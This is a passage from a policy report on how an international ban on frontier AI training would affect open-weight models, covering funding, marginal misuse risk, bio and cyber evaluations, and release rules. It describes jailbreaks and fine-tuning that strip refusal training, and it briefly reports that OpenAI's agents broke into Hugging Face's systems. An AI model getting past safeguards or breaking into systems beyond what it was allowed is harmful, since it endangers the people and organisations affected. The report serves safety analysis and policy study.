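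Barred firms' advantages would probably fade. Researchers who wanted to work on the strongest models could do so only at MAGIC, whose non-compete clauses would stop them from coming back. Firms could also rent out their chips instead of training models on them. At $2 an hour each, 10,000 H100s would bring in up to $175 million a year, with no risk of a failed training run. A barred firm is therefore most likely to produce a strong open model in the first year or two of a ban, before its staff leave and its hardware ages.

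### Why firms give models away

A company that publishes a model gives up some sales of access to it and hopes to gain more elsewhere.

Meta makes its money from advertising. When it released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that publishing models did not undercut Meta's revenue because selling access to them was not its business. He also didn't want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed models. A free model pushes down the price of the competitor's product, which helps companies that use AI in their own services but don't sell it. Meta came to this strategy partly by accident. As Björkegren (2026) recounts in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Meta offered the first Llama only to approved researchers, someone leaked the weights a week later, and Meta at first tried to have the copies taken down. Under a joint project, Meta would have the same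 reason to publish, but the competitor would be the project rather than OpenAI.

Nvidia gains from open models by selling chips, which every organisation that runs its own model needs. It publishes the Nemotron models, and The ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models, described the company in November 2025 as arguably the leading open developer in the United States since Llama 4. Nvidia also pays for other developers' open models. In August 2025, Nvidia and the US National Science Foundation pledged $152 million, about half each, to the non-profit laboratory Ai2. A ban that left one body as the only buyer for the largest training clusters would give Nvidia another reason to cultivate smaller customers.

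Alibaba rents out computing power, and companies that adapt its Qwen models may run them on its cloud. Qwen also shows how a free model can become a standard. By August 2025, according to the ATOM Project, adaptations of Qwen made up more than 40% of new language models on Hugging Face each month, while Llama's share had fallen from nearly half to 15%. Academics also used Qwen for much of their reinforcement learning research. The tools and methods that outsiders build around Qwen are likely to work with Alibaba's next model too.

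Mistral, a French start-up, releases open models partly to attract customers for its paid ones. It usually publishes its smaller models under a licence that allows almost any use, but it charges companies that want to use Mistral Large 2 commercially. The free models gave the new firm a large audience. Its early releases were so popular that European models almost overtook American ones in total downloads in April 2024.

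Publishing can also help with hiring. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that open release was more a cultural choice than a commercial one, and that it attracted talented people. This advantage might matter more under a ban, because an excluded developer could offer researchers public credit for their work, while MAGIC would have its researchers sign non-disclosure agreements.

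Z.ai makes money from open weights in the most direct way, by running its own models for paying customers. The largest open models need dozens of chips and a lot of engineering, so most customers would rather pay someone else to run them. But other companies can sell the same service. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such company, Fireworks, handles more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March. Z.ai is considering deals in which global cloud companies would host its open models and share the revenue, according to Ekonomim's *Çinli yapay zekâ şirketi Z.ai’nin geliri yüzde 400 arttı*.

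Governments also have reasons to fund open models. The ATOM Project calls for the United States to maintain several laboratories that train them, each with at least 10,000 of the best chips. It argues that researchers build on whatever models they can inspect and change, so the country that publishes the best ones will attract their work. It also raises concerns about hidden flaws and censorship in Chinese models. A government outside the joint project would have a stronger motive, because the joint project could cut off that government's access to closed models.

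### Do trailing firms open their models and leading firms close them?

If trailing firms tend to publish, a ban should produce more open models, since it would leave every excluded developer behind the project. There is some evidence that they do. Björkegren compared 23 open and 24 closed releases between late 2022 and August 2025 and found that the open models tended to be further behind the best model at the time. OpenAI published its first language model in full, released GPT-2 in stages and kept GPT-3 closed. The company cited the risk of misuse, but critics pointed out that it stopped publishing at about the time its models became worth selling.

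Causation may partly run the other way, because a firm that gives its models away earns less and may fall behind as a result. The pattern also has clear exceptions. Meta was well behind the frontier in April 2026 when it released Muse Spark as a closed model, although it promised in August to publish the weights of a later version. Alibaba has never led the world and publishes most of the Qwen family, but it kept its flagship Qwen Max models closed. Some leading firms publish models other than their best. Google has its Gemma series, and OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b two days before GPT-5, which scored nine points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

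These cases fit a simpler rule, that firms publish the models they don't expect to sell. A trailing firm has more such models, but it may still keep one closed if customers will pay for it. An excluded developer's sales would depend on whether the frontier project sold access to its own models. If MAGIC released nothing for years, the best excluded developer would have the best model on the market and a strong reason to keep it closed. MacAskill's project would sell access to stronger models at low prices, so an excluded developer would have less to lose by publishing, but also less income to pay for its next model.

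### What else could an excluded developer do?

The most obvious alternative to open release is to sell access to a closed model trained below the threshold. A ban would make this more attractive in one respect. Barred firms would all face the same training limit, so none could win by spending more on a single run, and their methods and data would matter more. Publishing a model would give rivals a strong teacher for distillation, which could wipe out a lead that took years of experiments to build.

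A firm could also switch to the narrow systems that MAGIC would still allow. Under MacAskill's plan, it could buy a stake in the project. Forethought's draft treaty invites companies worth more than $1 trillion to become members. It reserves 23% of the equity for members other than the founders, and companies that buy some would receive profits but no votes. A large technology company that held a stake would lose money if it undercut the project with a free model. Selling shares to companies could therefore discourage them from releasing such models, though the draft doesn't say that this is the purpose.

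So the second premise holds for only some firms. Companies that earn their money from advertising, chips or cloud computing would still have good reasons to publish. A company whose only product is a model would probably publish its smaller or older models and sell its best one, as Mistral does.

### Who pays for open models today?

Z.ai is the best-documented case because it publishes its accounts. CAISI puts its 2025 revenue at $105 million, and its market value at $7 billion when its shares began trading in Hong Kong in January 2026 and $65 billion on 17 July. The figures in the table come from Z.ai's interim results and its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, which it issued under its earlier English name, Knowledge Atlas Technology.

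| Millions of yuan | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 312 | 724 | 954 |
| Share of revenue from its API and cloud platform | 16% | 26% | 87% |
| Gross profit (revenue minus the cost of providing the service) | 176 | 297 | 252 |
| Research and development | 2,195 | 3,180 | 2,131 |
| Adjusted loss | 2,466 | 3,182 | 1,964 |

In 2025, Z.ai spent more than four yuan on research and development for every yuan of revenue. By the first half of 2026, it was spending a little over two. Its revenue has never covered the cost of developing its models, so investors have paid for most of it. Z.ai could have covered its 2025 research spending, about $460 million, by selling new shares worth 0.7% of its July market value. Selling many new shares pushes the price down, but the small share needed shows how little Z.ai depended on revenue from customers.

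Its sales have since grown quickly. Management said that August's revenue, multiplied by twelve, came to $1.6 billion, according to Huxiu's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026). That would mean Z.ai took in almost as much in August as in the first half of the year. Even so, a full year at that pace might not pay for its research. Z.ai kept 24.6% of its API revenue as gross profit in the first half. At that margin, $1.6 billion in revenue would leave about $390 million, while research spending at the first-half rate would be about $630 million a year. Z.ai says it has cut its cost per token by 80% since the beginning of the year, so the margin may improve.

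Z.ai's first-half revenue was about 30% below analysts' expectations, as Lianhe Zaobao reported in *中国AI企业智谱上半年营收逊于预期 亏损局面仍在持续* (2026), and Chinese developers are in a price war. However, The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (2026) cites a J.P. Morgan forecast that Z.ai will make an adjusted profit by 2028.

MiniMax, another Chinese developer of open models, is in a similar position. Its revenue nearly quadrupled to $117 million in the first half of 2026, while its adjusted loss more than doubled. At its latest monthly rate, its revenue is about $800 million a year. The two firms' combined annualised revenue is less than 4% of Anthropic's, which had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

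Other open developers rely on a parent company or on public money. Meta, Nvidia and Alibaba can pay for open models from other profits as long as their managers see a benefit. State support is small by comparison. The $152 million for Ai2 is meant to last five years, which is about $30 million a year, and half of it comes from Nvidia. Renting the 10,000 chips that the ATOM Project considers the minimum for a leading laboratory would cost about $175 million a year. Those chips could complete a dozen runs of 10^25 FLOP in that time, or fewer runs and many experiments. Many governments could afford this if they thought it was important.

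#### How much do people use open models?

Nobody can count the use of models on private machines, so every measure of use is incomplete. By August 2025, leading American and Chinese open models had each reached about 300 million downloads on Hugging Face, and European ones about 100 million. But a single company may download a model hundreds of times for testing and never use it beyond that. The number of tokens processed is a better measure. Z.ai tested GLM-5.3-Flash anonymously on two platforms that let developers choose between models, and says developers used it for more than 62 trillion tokens in six days. Heavy use still brings in little money when tokens are cheap, and Z.ai charges a tenth as much for this model as for GLM-5.2.

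#### Would a ban make open models cheaper to fund?

A training limit would cap the size of training runs, so an excluded developer would no longer have to match rivals who could afford a run ten times larger. At the rental prices used earlier, a final run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million, less than 5% of what Z.ai spent on research in six months. The developer would still have to pay for salaries, experiments and serving customers.

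A ban could hurt funding much more through investors' expectations. Investors who valued Z.ai at over 600 times its 2025 revenue were betting on what it might become, and many would probably sell if the law barred it from frontier training. Opinion of the company has already changed quickly. Its shares began trading at HK$116, reached HK$2,980 in June and had fallen to HK$1,195 by the end of August. For firms like Z.ai, this makes the third premise the weakest of the four.

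### What if the joint project sold cheap access?

MacAskill would give countries in good standing "cheap restricted API access" to the project's models. Some of those countries are among the places where an excluded developer could most easily find customers, and Z.ai now earns most of its income from API sales.

Thin margins make that income vulnerable to price cuts. In the first half of 2026, Z.ai's API business had revenue of 825 million yuan and a gross profit of about 203 million. If competition had forced it to cut prices by 10%, with the same costs and token sales, revenue would have fallen by 82.5 million yuan and gross profit by about 40%. A 25% cut would have wiped out the gross profit, leaving nothing to put towards research.

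MacAskill doesn't define "cheap," so it is unclear whether prices would fall that far. Open models already cost 70–90% less than closed models of equal capability, according to two studies that Björkegren cites. The project could therefore charge half as much as today's closed laboratories and still charge more than Z.ai. But customers also respond to quality. In one marketplace, open models' share varies with both their relative price and their relative capability. The project's models would improve faster, so it could take customers from open developers even at a higher price.

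The project would also have reasons not to set prices too low. Its members would invest for a return, and the countries in good standing would together hold 10% of the equity. That stake might also weaken open developers, because a government that receives a share of the project's profits has less reason to subsidise a competitor.

Some customers would stay with open models at almost any price. They include companies that need to modify the model or keep their data on their own machines, and anyone whose work the project's restrictions rule out. Z.ai has long sold to such customers by installing its models on their computers. In 2025, its gross margin on these installations was about 49%, compared with 19% for its cloud business. But it has been scaling them back, and revenue from them fell by a fifth in the first half of 2026, to 129 million yuan. A joint project might make installations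 worth pursuing again, but they probably could not pay for research on Z.ai's present scale.

The project would refuse to sell in countries that were not in good standing, so developers there would not have to compete with it at home. But the members' ban on AI-related trade would cut these developers off from most of their foreign customers, and their governments would probably have to pay for the models.

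### What do financial markets expect from open models?

Björkegren looked for evidence in the bond market. Earlier research by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi had found that yields on long-term US government bonds fell around the release of major AI models, nearly all of them closed. Björkegren repeated the analysis with the open releases included, using a window from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after it. Releases often come close together, so he estimated their effects jointly:

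Δy = μ + Σα + Σβ + ε

Here Δy is the change in a bond's yield on a given day, μ is the average daily trend, and ε is the residual. The α terms are the effects of open releases on each day of the window, and the β terms are the same for closed releases. The sum of the α values is the total effect of an open release over the window.

Yields on 30-year government bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open ones. The difference is statistically solid, but in several checks the rise around open releases was hard to distinguish from the general trend. Differences in the models' performance, distance from the frontier or country of origin did not explain the pattern. With all 47 releases pooled, the effect was close to zero.

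The results don't show why investors react differently. Björkegren suggests that open models may lead a wider range of firms to borrow and invest in AI, which would push interest rates up. Investors may also expect open models to bring faster growth or greater danger. The method assumes that release dates are unrelated to other news that moves bonds, which is hard to confirm with so few releases. If the borrowing explanation is right, investors expect the benefits of open models to go largely to the firms that use them. That would be good for the wider economy but wouldn't help a developer pay for the next model.

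Evidence that open releases hurt closed competitors would support the displacement argument more strongly, because hurting them is one of Meta's possible motives. In 2023 and 2024, shares in several large American technology companies fell around open releases relative to closed ones. But many of these results are not statistically significant, and some disappear when the 2025 releases are included.

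### Would the open models be better than without a ban?

A ban could only hold back DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, which already publish their best models. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep theirs closed, so if the project excluded one of them and it began to publish, people would have open models they would not otherwise have had.

The threshold determines which effect is larger. If the limit were 10^27 FLOP, existing open developers would lose little at first, and a leading laboratory that turned to open release could publish a model close to today's frontier. That would immediately remove most of open models' six-to-eight-month lag behind the frontier. If the limit were 10^24 FLOP, even the best laboratory could train only a small model, and most of today's open models would have no lawful successor of the same size.

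An excluded laboratory could publish the weights of a closed model it had finished before the ban, without training anything new, because neither design for a joint project has a rule about models that firms already own. It would more likely keep selling access to the model, especially under a low threshold, because no other outside firm could lawfully train an equally capable one for years. But a laboratory that was running out of money might sell the weights to someone with different plans, or release them to try to attract customers for other services.

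Over a longer period, open developers would have less to copy if the project hid its models. Cloutier and colleagues divide the recent history of language models into three eras and measure how long open developers took to match the first important closed model of each. In the second era, open developers took eight and a half months to catch up with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. In the third, they took less than five months to overtake Claude Opus 4.5, with Kimi K2.6. Each time, Cloutier and colleagues say, a leading laboratory released a new kind of model, and other firms worked out how the laboratory had built it and then reproduced it. The choice of eras and tests affects the result, and the researchers still prefer a closed model for their own work, even though Kimi K3 may score higher on their tests.

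The fourth premise is therefore most plausible for a year or two under a high threshold, if the project has excluded at least one leading closed laboratory. Later, or under a low threshold, open models would probably be worse than without the ban.

### Could restricting access make AI less safe?

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes makes a related argument about the people who use open models. Most countries can't train their own model. Only 39 have public cloud data centres run by the large providers, and only 30 of those offer GPUs. With open weights, countries that can't train a model can still run and adapt a capable one without depending on a foreign company. If governments restrict those weights without offering an alternative, he expects people to use unapproved AI through informal channels, countries to depend more on foreign cloud companies, and demand to move to suppliers outside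 Western regulation. In each case, regulators would see less of what is going on.

Gomes supports this with evidence from existing restrictions. US authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity managers, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisations had banned. He also compares open weights to encryption software, which the United States could not stop from spreading in the 1990s because anyone could copy it. Export controls have worked better on physical goods. He would therefore allow open release and build safeguards into the chips that train and run the models.

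The $160 million smuggling figure is worrying because that much money would buy roughly 5,000 H100s at about $31,000 each, enough to complete a 10^25 FLOP training run in two months. The actual number of smuggled chips was probably lower, since some were more expensive H200s.

But evidence that people evade a restriction doesn't show that it makes the world less safe. To show that, Gomes would have to compare the total harm with and without the restriction, which he does not attempt. The survey covers employees who break company rules, usually with ordinary commercial products, so it is weak evidence of what happens when nobody can get a strong model. Even a restriction that some people evade could also give defenders some extra months to prepare. Gomes accepts that access limits can reduce real risks, particularly from extreme capabilities. He claims only that displacing users may cancel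 out the gain if they have no supervised alternative.

MacAskill's plan would provide cheap, restricted access, which closely resembles the subsidised, supervised access that Gomes thinks would keep more activity visible. The plan would not address Gomes's other main concern, dependence, because the project's members could vote to cut off a government that relied on it. Such a government would have good reason to keep an open model running as a backup, even if that model were weaker.

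## What harm could open-weight models below the threshold do?

Criminals can keep copies of open models, just as governments can keep them as backups. The harm this could do depends on what the model can do and what the criminal could have done without it. A training limit gives only rough protection. By Epoch AI's estimates, a limit of 10^25 FLOP would have allowed both gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and researchers have tested both for dangerous abilities.

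### What changes once the weights are public

The developer of a closed model can train it to refuse harmful requests. The developer can also use software to screen questions and answers, have staff look for misuse, and ban customers who break the rules. Someone who downloads an open model gets only the refusal training, which people with access to the weights can often reverse easily, according to UK AISI. Gomes reports that the institute found a small amount of further training, finished within minutes, can undo current safeguards.

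Closed models have weaknesses too. Gomes cites research in which fine-tuning through the developer's own service also weakened a closed model's safeguards. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards on many subjects) in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But xAI and Google can fix their models for every user at once, whereas Z.ai couldn't make anyone install a safer version of an open model if it published one.

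A developer also cannot take a release back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that sites such as Hugging Face can remove a model, which stops many casual users. Anyone who already has a copy can keep it and pass it on. Companies that built products on the model also inherit its flaws.

A company that runs a model on its own servers may notice a customer planning an attack, but developers can't see what people do with a model they have downloaded to private machines. A lack of reported attacks with open models is therefore weak evidence that there have been few.

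Finally, a published model can become more capable later. DeepSeek made the much stronger R1 from V3's base with a little further training, and anyone with the same skills could have done this with the public weights. Better scaffolds can also raise a model's performance without changing the weights. Tests before release therefore establish only a minimum for what a model can do. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

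### How well do GLM-5.2's own safeguards work?

CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 as Z.ai had published them, ran the model on its own servers, and tested whether it would help with harmful requests. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 hacking requests with an openly malicious purpose, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, in which the model has up to 300 turns to build a working attack on a known software flaw. Those tasks have no stated criminal purpose, and defenders do this kind of work too.

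GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so some of that detail may have been useless.

SaferAI, a non-profit, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web, citing TechCrunch. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test with it. SaferAI's result for GLM-5.2 is worse than CAISI's, but the two evaluations probably conflict less than they appear to. If SaferAI's hacking tasks were more like ExploitBench than like CAISI's openly malicious requests, GLM-5.2 behaved the same way in both.

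These results matter most for people who lack the skill or patience to modify a model. A model's abilities matter much more than its refusals when the attacker is determined. CAISI calls the results a lower bound on misuse because it tried only prompts and tested no version without the refusal training. One skilled person can remove the safeguards and publish the modified model, as people have done with many earlier open models.

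### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss-120b

OpenAI tried to measure those abilities before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained a version of the model to stop refusing requests, then trained it further to be as good as possible at either biology or hacking. They assumed an attacker who had skilled engineers and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time but could not build such a model from scratch.

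| Tests | Compared with OpenAI's o3 | Compared with other open models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology tests | One point better on one, worse on three | About level or better |
| SecureBio's four biology tests | About level on average | 3–5 points better than DeepSeek-R1 |
| Hacking competition problems | Worse | Not compared |
| Five simulated networks | Both scored 0% without hints | Not compared |

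OpenAI labels models "High" if they could, for example, give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. It had judged o3 to be below that level. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss-120b did not reach High. OpenAI then released the model.

Training specifically for hacking barely helped. The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or abandoning a promising approach too early. Repeated attempts helped more, but Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level problem to solve 75% of them. Only an attacker working unobserved on a copy of the software could easily make that many attempts.

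OpenAI had an interest in this result because it wanted to release the model. But it used its own best training methods, and SecureBio, an outside non-profit, helped with some of the tests. The comparison with other open models is also biased against OpenAI, because Wallace and colleagues did not give those models the same extra training and so underestimated them. On the other hand, the data they used to train OpenAI's model covered only some of the relevant skills, and they used simple scaffolds.

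The study's main weakness now is its age, because governments can learn very little about the next model from a worst-case test of an earlier one. In 2025, neither gpt-oss-120b nor o3 could get through a simulated network without hints. By July 2026, Kimi K3 had completed UK AISI's simulated network attack once. The two exercises differ, but governments can no longer assume that open models will fail at long attacks.

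### Can AI help a novice in a biology laboratory?

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether people who follow a model's advice succeed at a laboratory bench, which written tests can't show. The trial recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that is not known to cause disease. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off.

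Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, the main outcome, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), so AI made no significant difference. A larger share of people with AI succeeded at the first task, growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), though chance could explain this (P = 0.059). Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore pooled the results for all five tasks after the trial, and estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further, and more of them completed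 the step at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. The evidence points to a modest benefit and makes a very large one unlikely, at least for novices using the models of mid-2025.

All the models in the trial were closed, but the results are relevant to open ones. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well overall as GPT-5, which the volunteers could use for their last two weeks. The models in the trial also ran without classifiers, which made using them more like using an open model. The trial therefore gives some idea of what the open models of early 2026 might do for a novice, if they are as good at biology as they are in general.

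It shows much less about experts, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask better questions. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. This does not mean Anthropic found that it would. Anthropic could keep its safeguards on that model, but GLM-5.2, which can be downloaded, matched it on CAISI's hacking tests within months. According to The Next Web, SaferAI also found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind the leading closed models on biology tasks. If Opus 4.6 could give a weapons programme real help, a downloadable model may already be able to do so, or may be able to soon.

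### Marginal risk

A model that can give dangerous advice may add little danger if people can get the same advice elsewhere. Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing models, search engines and closed services make possible. The control group in Hong and colleagues' trial had the internet, so the trial measured something similar for AI as a whole.

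How much harm an open-weight model could add depends on what it is compared with. gpt-oss-120b might help an attacker noticeably more than a search engine alone, but it added little to the open models already available in August 2025, since another open model had already scored at or near gpt-oss-120b's level on most of OpenAI's biology tests. This was part of OpenAI's case for releasing it.

The same reasoning works for every developer that isn't first. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of success with today's tools, and each new release raises that chance by a tenth. The first release raises it to 1.1%, and after ten releases it is 2.6%. Yet the tenth developer could truthfully say that its model added only about a quarter of a percentage point. Bengio and colleagues warn about this build-up, as do Wallace and colleagues, who recommend that developers also consider absolute risk, meaning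 the total danger a model poses whatever else is available.

Zhang adds that marginal risk is hard to measure because researchers often can't agree on what to compare a model with. If a joint project replaced today's closed services with tightly supervised access, attackers would lose one of their alternatives to open models, so a new open model would add more risk than the same model does now.

Existing open models, however, limit the marginal risk from new ones, especially under a low threshold. Under a ban at 10^24 FLOP, new models might take years to match Kimi K3. Until then, most of them would give attackers little that they couldn't already get from Kimi K3. A model that performed nearly as well on far cheaper hardware would be an exception. Under a ban at 10^27 FLOP, an excluded laboratory could publish a model stronger than any earlier open model, and the marginal risk could be large.

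### What would people lose without open weights?

The features that make open models risky also make them useful. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone. A business can build on a version that no supplier can change or withdraw, often at a much lower price. Bengio and colleagues add that local developers can adapt open models to languages that large companies neglect.

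Outside researchers also depend on open weights. UK AISI's Model Transparency team uses them for safety work that needs access to a model's parameters. CAISI could assess GLM-5.2 without Z.ai's cooperation because it could download the model. Before Kimi K3's weights were public, the two institutes could run only some of their usual tests on it. If a joint project kept its weights private, outsiders would have to rely on its own account of its models or on whatever inspection it allowed.

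Defenders use open models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more, The Next Web reports. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Hugging Face is only one company, and it employs many AI specialists, so its success doesn't settle the argument. Zhang cites early polling in which experts leaned towards thinking AI favours attackers in cybersecurity, at least in the short term.

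Open models would provide a check on a joint project's power, which is their benefit most specific to such a project. If the project were the only source of capable AI, it could raise its prices, refuse service to a critic or cut off a government in a dispute. People with a good open model could use that instead. This benefit is hard to quantify, but it would be greatest when the project behaved badly, which is also when supervised access would be least dependable. An open model several years behind would be a much weaker check.

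### Can safeguards survive modification?

Developers could keep more of these benefits if they could publish a model that nobody could make dangerous. Most attempts train a finished model to suppress its dangerous knowledge, but a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, can usually bring it back. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead tried to prevent a model from learning the dangerous material.

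Researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of text. Before training, they used software to search each document for terms linked to biological threats. In the strictest version, they removed every document with at least two such terms, about 8% of those used in pre-training. In a milder version, they ran a small classifier on some of the flagged documents and restored those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

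The filtered models did badly on questions used as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge, but their other abilities did not suffer. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore this knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this further training as models whose safeguards were added after initial training.

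But 300 million tokens is less than a thousandth of the text the models were first trained on, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that an attacker who can do this much training could do more. They think good data would be harder to get, since the research dataset they used, together with its test questions, cost over $200,000 to make. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone supplies with the question. A second safeguard helped with that, but every defence they tested failed when they both supplied such information and trained the model further.

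It isn't clear how well filtering works for larger models. By the formula 6ND, O'Brien and colleagues' models took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP to train, roughly 0.5% of the total for gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI filtered gpt-oss-120b's data for hazardous biology and roughly halved the amount from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found that it still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar model without the same reduction. This shows that a little filtering may achieve nothing, but it doesn't refute O'Brien and colleagues, because removing every flagged document is a much stronger measure than halving some datasets.

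Filtering training data probably works better against biological misuse than against hacking. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents. Hacking draws on general programming skill, so a developer that removed everything relevant would have a model few people wanted. Filtering also does nothing about the open models that people already have. No published method yet meets the condition in MacAskill's treaty that nobody could realistically modify the project's models to make them unsafe.

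### The lag as time to prepare

If developers can't make open models safe against modification, society has to be ready for whatever those models can do. Until open models catch up, defenders with access to the best closed models can use them to find and repair weaknesses, which is why UK AISI describes open models' lag behind closed ones as preparation time. For hacking, UK AISI estimates a lag of four to seven months, which is short but long enough to repair a good deal of software.

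Other defences take longer. Bengio and colleagues list measures against biological attacks that include screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences, detecting outbreaks early and stockpiling vaccines and other medical supplies. Several of these need new laws, factories or international agreements, so half a year is unlikely to be enough to put them in place. Bengio and colleagues also find little concrete evidence of how well such measures work against threats from AI.

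A joint project could give defenders more time. By the earlier estimate, three years of a 10^25 limit might stretch the lag to between 1.3 and 2.3 years. The benefit would depend on how the project used its lead. If it let software companies and hospitals use its models early, they could repair their systems before open models caught up. If it kept its models and their abilities secret, defenders might not know what to prepare for until open models had the same abilities. MacAskill's plan would also deny countries not in good standing access to the project's models, although attackers could use open models against those countries' hospitals and power grids as easily as anyone else's.

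## Would an agreement limit open release itself, and by compute or by capability?

Governments that wanted more time to prepare for a dangerous open model could forbid its developer from publishing it. None of the three main proposals clearly forbids outside developers from publishing models. All three limit how much compute outsiders may use for training but, on a plain reading, let them publish any model they lawfully train. An agreement that also restricted publication would have to define which weights nobody may publish, either by the compute used to train them or by what the model can do.

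### Limits on training, publication and use

A limit on training determines which models can exist. A limit of 10^25 FLOP would bar an excluded developer from training a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, even if it intended to keep the weights private. A limit on publication would let the same developer train the model and sell access to it, but not give the weights away. A limit on use applies to whoever runs the finished model. A government might require a licence to run models on large clusters, for example, or hold companies liable for what their modified models do.

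An excluded laboratory could still release a closed model it had already finished, unless the agreement limited publication as well as training.

Limits on use are hard to apply to open weights. Scher and colleagues suggest that their coalition could, if necessary, ban countries outside the agreement from using AI models through APIs. That would cut those countries off from closed models but not from models they had already downloaded. Gomes would instead put the control in the chips, which would be able to prove what they are running and would restrict large workloads nobody has vouched for. This could limit how people use a public model, but only on chips with the mechanism.

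### Each proposal's terms on release

| | MAGIC | Intelsat for AGI | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| The project's own weights | Safety checks before any release | Two-thirds vote | No project |
| Outsiders' weights | "Nonproliferation" as an aim, without a rule | No rule | No rule in the articles on training and testing |
| Use of models | Narrow systems unrestricted | Restricted API access for countries in good standing | Existing models may run; large clusters monitored |

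Forethought's plan is the most specific about releasing the project's own weights. Its main proposal requires two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the nine founding members, while its draft treaty requires only the votes. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, so no release could pass without it. The other eight founders would hold 15% between them. If votes are counted as shares of all equity, the nine founders would together have 67%, just enough to publish a model without anyone else's consent.

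If feasible, the plan would also have the project encrypt its weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could read them unless six of the nine founders agreed. This would restore the founders' veto that the treaty's voting rule leaves out.

The treaty defines a safe model partly as one that cannot help rogue actors carry out catastrophic plans, such as making a new biological weapon. This standard applies only to the project's models. An outside firm could train a model with 9 × 10^26 FLOP, discover that it gave real help with such a weapon, and publish the weights without breaking the treaty, though national law might forbid it. Above 10^27 FLOP, the project could presumably refuse to approve a run unless the firm promised to keep the weights private, but the treaty contains no such condition.

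Hausenloy and colleagues worry less about models below MAGIC's threshold. They acknowledge that people could misuse these models, but argue that the models act under supervision and that human oversight and evaluation can largely control them. This described most models reasonably well in 2023, but it fits open-weight models poorly now that Kimi K3 has completed a simulated network attack without help. Developers also cannot oversee copies that other people run. MAGIC's main enforcers would be cloud companies, which can refuse to host a large training run but have no role when a developer uploads a finished model.

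The MIRI draft comes closer to controlling release but does not quite do so. Its technical body could demand a copy of any model trained with more than 10^22 FLOP. If monitoring revealed worrying abilities, the body could pause that training run or a whole class of runs. It could also test finished models, but the stated purpose is to show whether the agreement's thresholds need to change. The articles on training and testing give the body no explicit power to stop owners from publishing finished models.

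Scher and colleagues suggest that, before any agreement, the United States work with China on standards for open-weight models and for testing them, with biological weapons as the example. They may have left such standards out of their draft agreement because they set its training limit below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous. If they are right about that level, a rule on publication would add little. Intelsat for AGI needs such a rule much more because its limit is a thousand times higher.

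### Why limit compute?

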